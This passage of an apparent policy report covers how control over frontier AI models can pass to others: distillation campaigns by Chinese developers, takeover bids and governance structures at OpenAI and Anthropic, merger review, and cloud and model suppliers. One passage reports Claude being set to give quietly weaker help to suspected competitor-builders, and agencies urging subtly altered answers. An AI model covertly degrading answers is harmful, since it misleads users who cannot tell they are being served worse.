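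| Z.AI (also called Zhipu) | Extracting billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026 |

The agencies describe distillation as the core of these companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement". They write that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a weaker charge than saying the government directed them.

Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic says it identified the companies from internet addresses, account data that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and reports from other firms that had seen the same activity. That is reasonable evidence, but Anthropic holds it, competes with the companies it accuses, and cites the campaigns to argue for chip export controls. Three agencies with their own intelligence sources make the accusations more credible, though they are not fully independent because Anthropic shares its findings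 with the authorities.

None of the six companies answered The Next Web's request for comment. Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington, called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development. When US officials raised the subject in Chengdu in July, their Chinese counterparts defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments. Moonshot told Chinese media that the gains in its Kimi K3 model came from changes to the architecture and denied that they came from distillation, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

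### How much ability passes to the student

Distillation amounts to stealing the weights only if the student acquires most of the teacher's abilities. The copier gets answers only to questions they thought to ask and the teacher did not refuse. The weights contain all of the teacher's abilities, including those the developer trained it not to use. Someone who steals the weights can remove the model's refusals and get help with a weapon, while a distiller who asks the same question is refused.

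Anthropic argues that a student model is unlikely to keep its teacher's safeguards, which is plausible because a training set of thousands of coding answers would contain few refusals. The student's owner can also add its own restrictions. Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude write "censorship-safe" alternatives to politically sensitive questions, probably to train DeepSeek's own models to avoid such subjects.

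Early experiments suggested that students mostly learned their teachers' style. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters were impressed at first, but closer tests showed that the students had learned ChatGPT's confident style but barely improved on tasks that the training examples did not cover.

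Reasoning traces changed this, at least for mathematics and code. In January 2025 DeepSeek reported distilling its own R1 model, with 671 billion parameters, into a Qwen model with 32 billion, using about 800,000 examples. R1 solved 79.8% of the problems in a hard American school mathematics competition, and the Qwen student solved 72.6%. A model of the same size that DeepSeek trained by trial and error, without a teacher, solved only 47%. DeepSeek owned R1 and could read every trace, which customers of Claude or GPT generally cannot do. The result explains why copiers work so hard to extract hidden reasoning, but a competition score is weak evidence that the student matches its teacher at everything else.

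It is harder to establish how much the accused companies gained. On the day Anthropic made its accusations, Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, published *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* An American official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. A clean test would be to train the same model twice, once with the American models' answers and once without. Only the accused companies could do that with their own models, and they have little reason to publish the result.

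The developers' countermeasures provide an indirect test. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) cites early evidence that new methods have cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) specifies that this data is measured in reasoning tokens. Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026) explains that one of the methods stops users from editing a conversation's history, a trick that could make a model reveal its reasoning.

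If the Chinese companies depended on those traces, their work should have slowed. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), another Reuters report, suggests that Z.AI's work did. Z.AI missed its November date for GLM-5.5, and one unnamed person blamed the improved safeguards in part. But the same month Z.AI released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, and said a new design made it as good as models three or four times its size. New US limits on renting chips abroad also took effect in November, so if the delay continues, it will be hard to separate their effect from that of the safeguards.

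Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that he expects measures against distillation to affect post-training, and therefore the updates between major releases, while a chip shortage would hurt the large pre-training runs needed for a new flagship model. This fits how distillation works, since it can quickly transfer particular skills to a company that already has a good model. For a competitor selling coding tools, those skills may be worth nearly as much as the weights. Stealing the weights is much more useful to anyone who wants the whole model, its hidden abilities, or a capable system without having to build one.

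### The reply that US developers did the same

US developers trained their models on books, articles and code, mostly without the creators' consent, and many of those creators have sued. Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's complaint alongside the company's September 2025 agreement to pay authors $1.5 billion. Critics consider it hypocritical for Anthropic to train on other people's work and then object when others train on its models' answers.

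If training a model on a novel does not take the novel, it is hard to see why training a student model on Claude's answers takes Claude. A developer can still object to false identities and evaded bans, which reading a public web page does not involve. But that objection concerns how the copier got the answers, and Anthropic's own record on how it obtained books is poor. A judge ruled in June 2025 that training on the books was fair use but keeping a library of pirated copies was not, and the later settlement dealt with the piracy. The US developers still have not consented to the copying, but these points weaken their claim to a special right over what others learn from their models.

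### What contracts and the law can reach

Reuters describes distillation itself as legal. A developer's first protection is its contract with its users. OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's forbid it without permission. But a contract binds only those who accept it, and a company that buys answers from a reseller, or downloads a collection that somebody else published, may never have done so. A US developer suing a Chinese customer that did accept the terms would have to prove the breach and then collect damages from a company in China. The developer can close the customer's account more quickly, but the customer can open another.

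Developers can also enforce their terms by changing how the model answers. In June 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5 would give less effective help with developing competing models, without telling the user (quoted in Willison 2026). Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. The three agencies have since recommended giving suspected distillers subtly altered answers. The Next Web objects that a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers and have no way of knowing.

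Copyright gives developers little protection against this kind of copying. It covers expression but not abilities, so a student model does not infringe copyright merely by writing code as well as Claude. A US appeals court also ruled in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) that a work needs a human author to be copyrighted, so most model answers have no copyright owner. Copying the developer's own software or written instructions, however, could infringe copyright.

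Trade-secret law is more promising for the developers, though uncertain. An answer sent to a paying customer is hardly secret, and US law expressly allows people to work out how a product functions by studying it. But it forbids obtaining secrets through misrepresentation, which could cover using fake accounts to extract reasoning that the developer deliberately hides. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), an appeals court held that collecting millions of public insurance quotes could still be an improper way to acquire the database behind them. A developer could argue that its model's answers are like those quotes and the model is like the database. The argument is weaker for models because the copied quotes reproduced part of the database, whereas a student model contains none of the teacher's weights.

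Export controls leave the same gap. Osmonbekov (2026) reports that they do not cover unauthorised distillation at scale, because the copier receives only answers, not the chips or the model. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in July that covert campaigns amounting to theft could bring sanctions or a place on the Entity List, which bars US firms from supplying listed companies without a licence. According to Zhou, the government had not listed any company for distillation by mid-October.

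## Gaining control through shares, staff and licences

Someone who buys an AI company gains more control over its models than a thief or a distiller does. A buyer normally needs the agreement of the company's board, but a hostile bidder tries to buy the company without it. Some companies have instead hired a developer's staff or licensed its models, which gave them much of what a purchase would.

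### How a hostile bid works

A bidder that the board has rejected can appeal directly to shareholders with a *tender offer*, a public promise to buy their shares at a set price, usually well above the market price. US rules require the offer to stay open for at least 20 business days. The bidder normally commits to buying the shares only if it would end up with more than half the votes, because a majority can elect new directors. A bidder can also wage a *proxy fight*, which is cheaper because it asks shareholders to vote for the bidder's candidates without selling their shares.

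Boards have several defences. Under a *poison pill*, every shareholder except the bidder may buy new shares at a discount once the bidder's holding reaches a threshold, often 15%. If the bidder owns 15 of a company's 100 shares and the other shareholders buy one new share for every share they own, the total rises to 185 and the bidder's stake falls to about 8%. A *staggered board* puts only a third of the directors up for election each year, so a bidder has to win two annual elections to replace a majority.

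These defences give a board time to bargain, but they may not stop a rich and determined bidder. Twitter's board adopted a poison pill in April 2022, the day after Elon Musk's offer of about $44 billion became public. It accepted the offer ten days later.

Twitter's shares traded publicly and carried one vote each. Many technology companies instead give their founders shares with extra votes, so a bidder can buy most of the company without gaining control. Suppose a founder owns 15 of a company's 100 shares at ten votes each, and the other 85 carry one vote each. The founder has 150 of the 235 votes, or 64%. A bidder who bought every other share would own 85% of the company but have only 36% of the votes. The founder could keep a majority of the votes with just over 9% of the shares.

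Two companies that develop leading AI models work this way. Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13% of Meta but has about 61% of its votes, and Google's two founders have just over half the votes in its parent company, Alphabet. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares.

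A private company is harder still to buy against its will. Its shares don't trade on an exchange, and its contracts with investors usually let the company block a sale or give the existing holders the right to buy first. A bidder may not know who owns the shares. A nonprofit foundation has no shares. Its directors hold its assets for a charitable purpose, usually choose their own successors, and answer to a state attorney general rather than to owners who might want to sell. A bidder can only make the directors an offer.

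### The Musk group's bid for OpenAI

Musk tried this with OpenAI. He had helped found it as a nonprofit in 2015, left its board in 2018, and started a competitor, xAI, in 2023. By early 2025 the nonprofit controlled a company worth well over $100 billion and was planning to give up that control so the company could raise money more easily. A charity can't lawfully give away a valuable asset, so the directors had to decide what the control was worth.

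On 10 February 2025 a group led by Musk, including xAI and several investment firms, offered $97.4 billion for the assets of OpenAI's nonprofit. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied on X, formerly Twitter, that he would buy Twitter for $9.74 billion instead. Two days later Musk's lawyers told a court that he would withdraw the bid if the board promised to preserve the charity's mission and stop the conversion. On 14 February the board unanimously rejected the offer, and its chairman, Bret Taylor, said that OpenAI was not for sale.

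Musk's bid could still have caused OpenAI trouble after its rejection, because it put a public price on the nonprofit's control and made it harder for the directors to give up that control for much less. OpenAI later called it a sham bid meant to disrupt a competitor. It also pointed out that Musk was offering to buy the charity's assets for a private group while asking a court to rule that nobody could transfer them for private gain. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. It credited discussions with civic leaders and the attorneys general of California and Delaware, so there is little basis for saying the bid changed its plans.

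Musk's lawsuit was the greater threat. He claimed that Altman and others had betrayed the charitable purpose he had donated money for, and he wanted the court to undo OpenAI's conversion and remove Altman from office. If the court had agreed, it could have changed who ran OpenAI without anyone persuading the board or buying a share. The case went to trial in Oakland in the spring of 2026. In May the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted that finding. The verdict left OpenAI's new structure in place but didn't settle whether the conversion had been proper.

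### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI's staff had already shown that a board could lose control of a decision even when no one had offered to buy the company. On 17 November 2023, four of the nonprofit's six directors dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. The other two were Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who lost his position as chairman and resigned the same day. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no seat on the board, and learned of the decision moments before the public did.

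Over the weekend, investors and senior staff pressed the directors to bring Altman back, but the directors looked for another chief executive. The Information, a technology news site, reported that they asked Dario Amodei of Anthropic to take the job and to consider merging the two companies, and that he declined both. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors, gave a somewhat different account under oath in 2025. He said that Anthropic had proposed a merger in which it would take over OpenAI's leadership, though he didn't know which side had made the first contact. He said the talks ended because of practical obstacles Anthropic had raised. He also described Helen Toner, another director, as the most supportive of the idea. Toner has disputed that description.

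A merger would have put OpenAI's models under a competitor's leaders within days. It would not have been a unilateral acquisition, because OpenAI's own board would have agreed to it. The staff and investors would probably have been furious, but they had no legal right to decide.

Late on Sunday the directors appointed Emmett Shear, the former head of the video service Twitch, as interim chief executive. Within hours Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group at Microsoft. On Monday, OpenAI's employees published a letter threatening to follow Altman and Brockman unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them of jobs for all of them. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, including Sutskever, who said he regretted his part in the dismissal.

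By the end of Tuesday the two sides had reached an agreement. Altman returned as chief executive, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board. The new board consisted of the fourth director, Adam D'Angelo, as well as Taylor and the economist Larry Summers.

The employees had several reasons to sign. Many admired Altman, and many thought the directors had explained themselves badly. They also had money at stake. They had been about to sell some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the sale would probably have fallen through if the company collapsed. The letter therefore doesn't show how staff would act in a dispute where their loyalty conflicted with their financial interests.

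Under the test of free consent, the directors' agreement that week still counts, so neither the staff nor Microsoft took control of OpenAI without its consent. The directors had the legal authority to dismiss Altman but no good way to make the dismissal last. However, the employees were free to resign, and the board had no right to their continued work. The directors' agreement would also count if the pressure had come from a cloud company declining to renew a contract. A stricter test would call the directors' surrender coerced, but it would also have to treat most successful strikes as coercion.

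Microsoft's position was unusually strong because it already had a licence to OpenAI's models. If the staff had moved, Microsoft would have had both the people who built the models and the right to use them, without buying OpenAI or asking its board for anything more. Nadella claimed in an interview that week that Microsoft had the rights and the people to continue even if OpenAI disappeared. Another company hiring the same 700 people would have had to train a new model first.

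### Microsoft's licence

OpenAI and Microsoft have rewritten their agreement since then. When OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025, Microsoft received about 27% of the new company, and the two companies published the licence's main terms. Microsoft may use OpenAI's models and products until 2032. These include any models OpenAI develops after reaching *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Under earlier agreements, OpenAI could have withheld such models by declaring that it had reached AGI.

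Under the 2025 terms, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research, which included confidential methods and models OpenAI keeps for internal use, were to end in 2030, or earlier if an independent panel confirmed that OpenAI had reached AGI. The companies specified that weights and fine-tuning code didn't count as research, so Microsoft keeps its rights to those for the full term.

In April 2026 the companies amended the agreement again. The licence still runs to 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI may now sell its products through any cloud provider.

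The published terms only summarise a much longer contract, but they give a fair idea of Microsoft's powers. Microsoft can run the models and can probably change them, since a right to the weights and the fine-tuning code would otherwise be of little use. It can stop the copies it runs for its own products. It can also disconnect OpenAI's copies, but because it hosts them, not because of the licence. Microsoft used to have part of the power to exclude, because OpenAI had promised not to offer the same rights to other companies, but it gave up most of that in April.

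OpenAI's board agreed to all this, so Microsoft has not taken anything without its consent. But the licence weakens OpenAI's defences against everyone else. An attacker who can't get into OpenAI's systems might get into Microsoft's, and anyone who gained control of Microsoft would also gain its rights under the licence, unless the contract says otherwise.

### Hiring the staff and licensing the model

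In 2024, large technology companies began making deals that combined a licence with mass hiring. The buyer pays a start-up for the right to use its technology and hires its leaders and many of its researchers. The start-up continues to exist, at least as a legal entity, and its investors receive most of the money. The amounts below come from press reports.

| Buyer and start-up | Date | Payment | Who moved |
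|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection | March 2024 | About $650 million | Two of the three founders and most of the 70 staff |
| Amazon and Adept | June 2024 | About $330 million | The chief executive and about two-thirds of the staff |
| Google and Character.AI | August 2024 | About $2.7 billion | Both founders and some of the researchers |
| Google and Windsurf | July 2025 | About $2.4 billion | The chief executive, a co-founder and some of the researchers |

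Hiring a start-up's key staff and licensing its technology is faster than buying the company. The buyer can leave behind the customers, debts and employees it doesn't want, and it hopes to avoid a review by competition authorities. The licence is usually non-exclusive, so the start-up keeps its weights and can still run its models, but it has few people left who know how to improve them. Inflection, which had offered a chatbot to the public, turned to selling AI services to businesses after its deal. Within days of Windsurf's deal, another start-up, Cognition, took over Windsurf's remaining staff and products.

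The boards of these start-ups consented by signing the agreements. Whether they were free to refuse depends on what they would have lost by refusing. California law makes most agreements not to work for a competitor unenforceable, so a large company could have hired the same people there without paying the start-up anything. A start-up that refused would have kept its models but lost its researchers. Since it had no right to keep them, its consent counts as free under the test. The payment also suggests that the start-ups had something to bargain with. Microsoft reportedly paid about $30 million of the $650 million for Inflection's promise not to sue over the hiring.

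A more serious doubt is whether the people who gave consent had a conflict of interest. A founder who is about to take a well-paid job with the buyer may also be advising the board to accept. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of Inflection, sat on the boards of both Inflection and Microsoft. This doesn't prove he did anything wrong, and Inflection's investors reportedly got back somewhat more than they had put in. But if the directors who approve a deal all stand to gain from it personally, their agreement is weak evidence of what the company wanted. A board can address this by leaving the decision to directors with no stake in the outcome.

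A competitor can easily hire away nearly all the staff of a start-up with 70 employees and one main product. Doing the same to a company the size of Anthropic, which had about 5,300 employees in September 2026, would be much harder, though the competitor might need only the few dozen people who understand the company's newest methods.

### What protects OpenAI today

OpenAI's main defence against a takeover is its nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, which has the special right to appoint every director of the company and to remove any of them at any time. The foundation also received about 26% of the company in October 2025, slightly less than Microsoft, but its control doesn't depend on that stake. Someone who bought all the shares held by Microsoft, employees and other investors would own about three-quarters of OpenAI but could not appoint any directors.

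The attorney general of Delaware, where OpenAI is registered, made this a condition of not opposing the restructuring. Her statement of October 2025 also requires the company's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, when they decide on safety and security. A foundation committee can halt a model's release. These conditions are harder to remove than an ordinary company rule because OpenAI has promised to notify the attorney general before significantly changing its governance.

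They are not permanent, however. A commentator told Fortune (2026) that it would not be surprising if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to relax the October 2025 agreement, should the company's structure lower its share price when it goes public.

The foundation's rights also offer little protection against the kind of pressure that worked in 2023, when the nonprofit board already had the legal power to choose OpenAI's leaders. Most of the foundation's directors sit on the company's board too, so a threat that swayed one board would probably sway the other.

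### Anthropic's trust and its founders' share

Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, and anyone can now buy its shares. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), the offer price of $83 a share valued the company at about $1.1 trillion. Very few bidders could raise that much, and even they couldn't win control, because the shares on sale don't carry enough votes.

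Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October, describes five classes of shares.

| Class | Holder | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One vote a share, up to 49.9% in total |
| F | A company belonging to the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters, from a single share |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
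| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters |

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has up to five members, none of whom has a financial interest in the company. Anthropic describes them as experts in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by the lawyers who designed the trust, explains that the company chose the first trustees and that serving trustees choose their successors. An outsider therefore can't buy or vote their way onto the trust, which elects four of the company's seven directors.

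Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) compares the seven drafts of the prospectus and finds that the first had no founder share, which left control with the trust alone. The final version protects control through both the trust and a founder share. The amendment of 10 November, which Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) summarises, kept both protections.

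The effect is stronger than in the earlier example of a founder with ten votes a share. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists founders' holdings that add up to about 1.7 billion ordinary shares, roughly an eighth of the company at the time of the listing. The founder share would still carry 50.1% of the votes if the founders sold or gave away nearly all of those shares, or if the company issued new ones.

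A bidder that bought every Class A share, including the founders' own, would have 49.9% of the votes. The trust would still choose four directors and the founders would still choose the other three through the founders' share, so the bidder couldn't choose any. It couldn't force through a merger either. Under Delaware law a merger normally needs approval from the board and then from a majority of the votes, so the trust's directors could reject it on the board and the founders could reject it in the vote. Buying the business partners' shares as well wouldn't help, because those shares become Class A when an unrelated buyer acquires them, and Class A can never have more than 49.9% of the votes in total.

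Anthropic told investors that these arrangements could hinder an unwanted merger, a tender offer or an attempt to remove directors, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, which cites CNBC. That seems an understatement as long as the trust and the founders agree.

The arrangement is weaker if the founders disagree. Each has one vote on how to use the founder share, and any four can direct it, as Wise (2026) notes in *Anthropic IPO Live*. If no majority forms, the founder share's votes are split in the same proportions as the public's. A bidder who owned most of the Class A shares would then also get most of the founder share's votes, and could win the three board seats that the trust doesn't fill. The trust's four directors could still outvote those three.

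The founder share also lapses if fewer than three of the seven remain in the group for 90 days. Anthropic has arranged for its board to split at that point into three groups serving three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. Companies once commonly used staggered boards like this to defend against hostile bids. The trust keeps its own share, which has no expiry date.

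The trust itself may not be firmly protected. Before the listing, according to Fortune, a large enough majority of Anthropic's investors could have terminated it. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees join them. On that reading, a company that wanted Anthropic's models would do better to win over the founders and staff than to buy shares. However, Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found that employees lose their voting shares if they go to work for a competitor, so a rival can't collect votes by hiring them. The same exhibits show that Amazon has capped its stake at 12%.

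The trust can't dismiss Anthropic's chief executive directly, but it can choose directors who might, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. That adds a step compared with OpenAI, whose old board dismissed Altman itself, but a determined majority of directors could still set off a similar crisis. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who advised Anthropic while it was designing the trust, said soon after the OpenAI crisis that she thought the same thing could happen at Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*.

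This protection requires public shareholders to give up their influence. If the founders run the company badly, these shareholders can sell their shares but can't replace the founders. The voting rules keep well-meaning bidders, as well as hostile ones, from gaining control of the models.

### Merger control and foreign-investment review

A buyer may need a government's permission even if the board agrees to the deal. Governments use *merger control* to protect competition. In the United States, the Clayton Act forbids acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition. The parties to most deals worth more than about $130 million must notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department and then wait, usually for 30 days, while officials decide whether to investigate. Officials who object normally have to persuade a court to stop the deal. The European Union, Britain and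 China have their own systems, and a large deal may need approval in all of them.

These reviews can stop purchases by even very large companies. In 2020, Nvidia agreed to pay $40 billion for Arm, whose designs are used in most smartphones and many data-centre chips. The FTC sued in December 2021, arguing that Nvidia could use Arm to hold back competing chip makers, and regulators in Europe also objected. Nvidia abandoned the purchase two months later.

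Deals that combine hiring with a licence are harder for competition authorities to classify because nobody buys a company. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided in September 2024 that Microsoft's deal with Inflection was a merger because Microsoft had taken over the team and its know-how. It cleared the deal because Inflection was too small a competitor for its loss to matter much. Germany's competition office also considered the deal a merger but had no power to review it because Inflection did almost no business in Germany. Authorities would be much less likely to clear a similar deal for a leading developer's staff on grounds of size.

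*Foreign-investment review* protects national security. In the United States, the Committee on Foreign Investment, a group of government departments led by the Treasury, examines foreign purchases of American businesses and some smaller foreign investments in companies that work on sensitive technology. The president can block a deal or order the buyer to sell, even years after the purchase if the parties never submitted it for review. Britain requires buyers to notify the government before they acquire more than 25% of a company in any of 17 sensitive fields, including AI. An American company bidding for an American developer doesn't have to go through the US committee, so merger control is the main legal check on such a bid.

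Officials who review a sale for harm to competition or security do not check whether the developer consented. They can block a sale that both boards want, and if they find no such harm, they can approve one that a board accepted under threat. A government that buys shares in a developer raises different problems, because it may also review the purchase.

In April 2026, China's main planning agency prohibited Meta's purchase of Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, and told the parties to undo it. Meta had announced the deal in December 2025, reportedly for more than $2 billion, and Chinese officials began reviewing it in January. Manus had started in China and moved to Singapore earlier in 2025. Both companies had agreed to the sale and neither was based in China, but the agency could still put pressure on them because Manus had founders and staff with ties to the country. Undoing such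 a purchase is harder than blocking it in advance, because returning the shares doesn't remove what Meta's engineers learned from any code they have already read.

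## The power of cloud hosts and model suppliers

Unlike a hostile bidder, a supplier doesn't have to win over shareholders or a board to gain power over a developer's models. The developer has already given it that power by contract, in return for chips, servers or customers. This power becomes dangerous if the supplier turns against the developer or a competitor buys the supplier.

### Who can stop what

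A model reaches its users through a chain of companies. Nvidia and a few others design the chips, and a cloud company or the developer itself installs them in a data centre. The developer trains and runs its model there, then sells access directly or through other companies' products. Each company can cut off the next, with very different effects.

| Company | What it can stop | What it can't stop |
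|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Future deliveries, and so the developer's growth | Chips already installed |
| Data-centre host | Every copy of the model in its buildings, at once | Copies running elsewhere |
| Model developer | A customer's access through the API | Copies of weights it has released |
| Product maker | Use of the model inside its product | Use of the model by other means |
| Download site for open weights | New downloads from that site | Copies people already have |

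A chip maker's power over a developer takes effect slowly. Nvidia says its chips contain no kill switch, so to hurt a developer, it would have to put that developer last in line for new chips. US Justice Department investigators have explored whether Nvidia unfairly offered more AI chips to customers who also bought its networking equipment and a second type of processor, according to Mint's *Could Nvidia control how AI models reach developers?* The inquiry may lead to no action, but extra chips are very valuable during a shortage.

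A cloud host can always shut down the copies of a model running in its buildings, because it controls the electricity and the network cables. Confidential computing can't prevent that, but it can stop the host from reading the weights or running the model for itself. Without confidential computing, the developer relies on a contract that forbids the host from looking at the weights. A contract is weaker protection, because a dishonest host could copy the weights and face a claim for damages only if the developer found out.

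Some hosts have permission to run the model. Amazon, for example, sells access to Claude through its own cloud service. Such a host can do more than switch the machines off, but only within the terms of its agreement.

### Renting from a rival

Several leading developers rent computing power from companies that build competing models. Anthropic rents from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. In its prospectus, it describes each of them as an investor, a competitor and a customer, according to Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026). OpenAI rents from Microsoft and from Amazon, the latter under a $38 billion agreement made in November 2025. Google rents from SpaceX, which absorbed Musk's xAI in February 2026 and now makes the Grok models.

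Anthropic also became a SpaceX customer in May 2026, three months after Musk had called Claude's behaviour "misanthropic and evil". It needed the computing capacity. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic had planned for its revenue and usage to grow tenfold in a year, but in the first quarter they grew at an annualised rate of 80 times. SpaceX offered it all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. The agreements also cover part of Colossus II, where SpaceX was training Grok 5 at the time, according to a passage from SpaceX's prospectus quoted by Willison (2026).

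The companies' filings show how easily each side can leave. Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX up to $120.5 billion by 2029, or about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity. Neither side can cancel the two agreements during their initial periods, which end in January and March 2027. After that, either side can end each agreement on 90 days' notice, so the first could end in April and the second in May or June. Google's contract with SpaceX has the same 90-day exit after 31 December 2026, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *SpaceX, Adding It Up*. By contrast, Infobae reports that Anthropic's contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft are mostly impossible to cancel unless one side commits a serious breach and fails to correct it. Those contracts protect Anthropic from a sudden withdrawal, but it has to pay for the capacity even if it doesn't use it.

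SpaceX wanted the short notice. Musk wrote in May that "the short term was our request, not Anthropic's". *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares his post with the two companies' filings.

Musk has also claimed a right to cut Anthropic off, writing on X that SpaceX reserves the right "to reclaim the compute" if a customer's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". Fortune (2026) and Euronews (2026) point out that this condition did not appear in the press release, and nobody has confirmed that it is in the contract. Willison presumes that Musk would decide what counts as harm, and calls the condition a new form of supply risk for Anthropic. The risk is greatest during the fixed periods, because once they end SpaceX can leave without giving a reason, and the condition would only let it skip the 90 days' notice.

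Ordinary cloud contracts let a host act faster than that. Amazon's standard customer agreement lets the company suspend an account immediately if, for instance, it determines that the customer's use creates a security risk or could expose Amazon to legal liability. Large developers negotiate their own terms and seldom publish them, so outsiders can't tell how many have accepted a clause like this.

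Ninety days is little time to replace a data centre. At the full rate, Anthropic pays SpaceX $9.3 billion a quarter, more than the $5.6 billion it spent on all its computing power in the second quarter of 2026. Much of the capacity that could replace SpaceX's will arrive later. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) counts $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments that depend on another company's financing, buildings or approvals, or that someone can terminate, and estimates that only $4.3 billion of this will fall due by the end of September 2027. If SpaceX left in the spring, Anthropic would keep running on its other hosts' machines, but it would probably have to ration its service or postpone training.

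In November an unconfirmed summary of a meeting between Anthropic and analysts claimed that the SpaceX contract would not last beyond mid-2027. Musk replied that SpaceX would be willing to take the capacity back but that he expected the opposite. Neither company had reported giving notice.

### The Cursor cut-off

Product makers depend on model developers much as developers depend on hosts. Software engineers use Cursor to write code with help from AI models by OpenAI, Anthropic and others. According to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Ends Cursor Partnership Over SpaceX Buyout*, a partnership in April 2026 gave SpaceX the option to buy Cursor for $60 billion or pay it $10 billion instead. SpaceX took up the option in June and completed the purchase, in shares, on 14 August. It wanted a coding tool that could compete with those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google, according to Fortune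 (2026), and had already begun training a model with Cursor.

After SpaceX acquired Cursor, OpenAI was supplying a competitor. On 28 August, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it intended to end the contract and proposed to shut off Cursor's access on 12 November. The contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after Cursor changed owners, and that date gave Cursor the longest notice possible. Until then, Cursor would keep the existing models but get no new ones, including Astra, OpenAI's next flagship.

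OpenAI's stated reason was that it could not trust SpaceX to obey its terms of service. It said that Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. Twitter and xAI now belong to SpaceX. The admission concerned distillation, which helps explain OpenAI's worry, because the owner of a popular coding tool may be able to collect a model's answers as they pass through the tool, without opening fake accounts.

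Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, replied that his company had trusted OpenAI's platform "to be neutral infrastructure for our business". He added that OpenAI's models served only about 5% of Cursor's traffic, as IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models* reports. Users could have avoided the cut-off by connecting their own OpenAI accounts or using Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud. Anthropic, whose models handled a large share of the traffic, promised more computing power for Claude in Cursor. Anthropic could have hurt Cursor far more than OpenAI, but it was renting machines from Cursor's new owner.

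The cut-off never happened. On 12 November OpenAI extended access without setting a new date, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. SpaceX renamed the tool Grok Build at the end of the month, and on 2 December OpenAI announced a new agreement. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* that the agreement covers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra, and adds stronger protections for how SpaceX may use the models and their outputs.

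OpenAI has not explained why it changed its mind. Clubic relays two guesses from the news site TechCrunch: OpenAI wanted more revenue before selling shares to the public, and SpaceX hoped to win OpenAI as a customer for its data centres. The threat may also have worked, if the new protections are the ones OpenAI had wanted. The companies have published neither the protections nor the price, so outsiders cannot tell what SpaceX gave up.

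OpenAI gave Cursor eleven weeks' notice, but Anthropic gave Windsurf less than a week's when it cut most of the coding tool's direct access to Claude in June 2025, amid reports that OpenAI would buy Windsurf.

### Nvidia and Hugging Face

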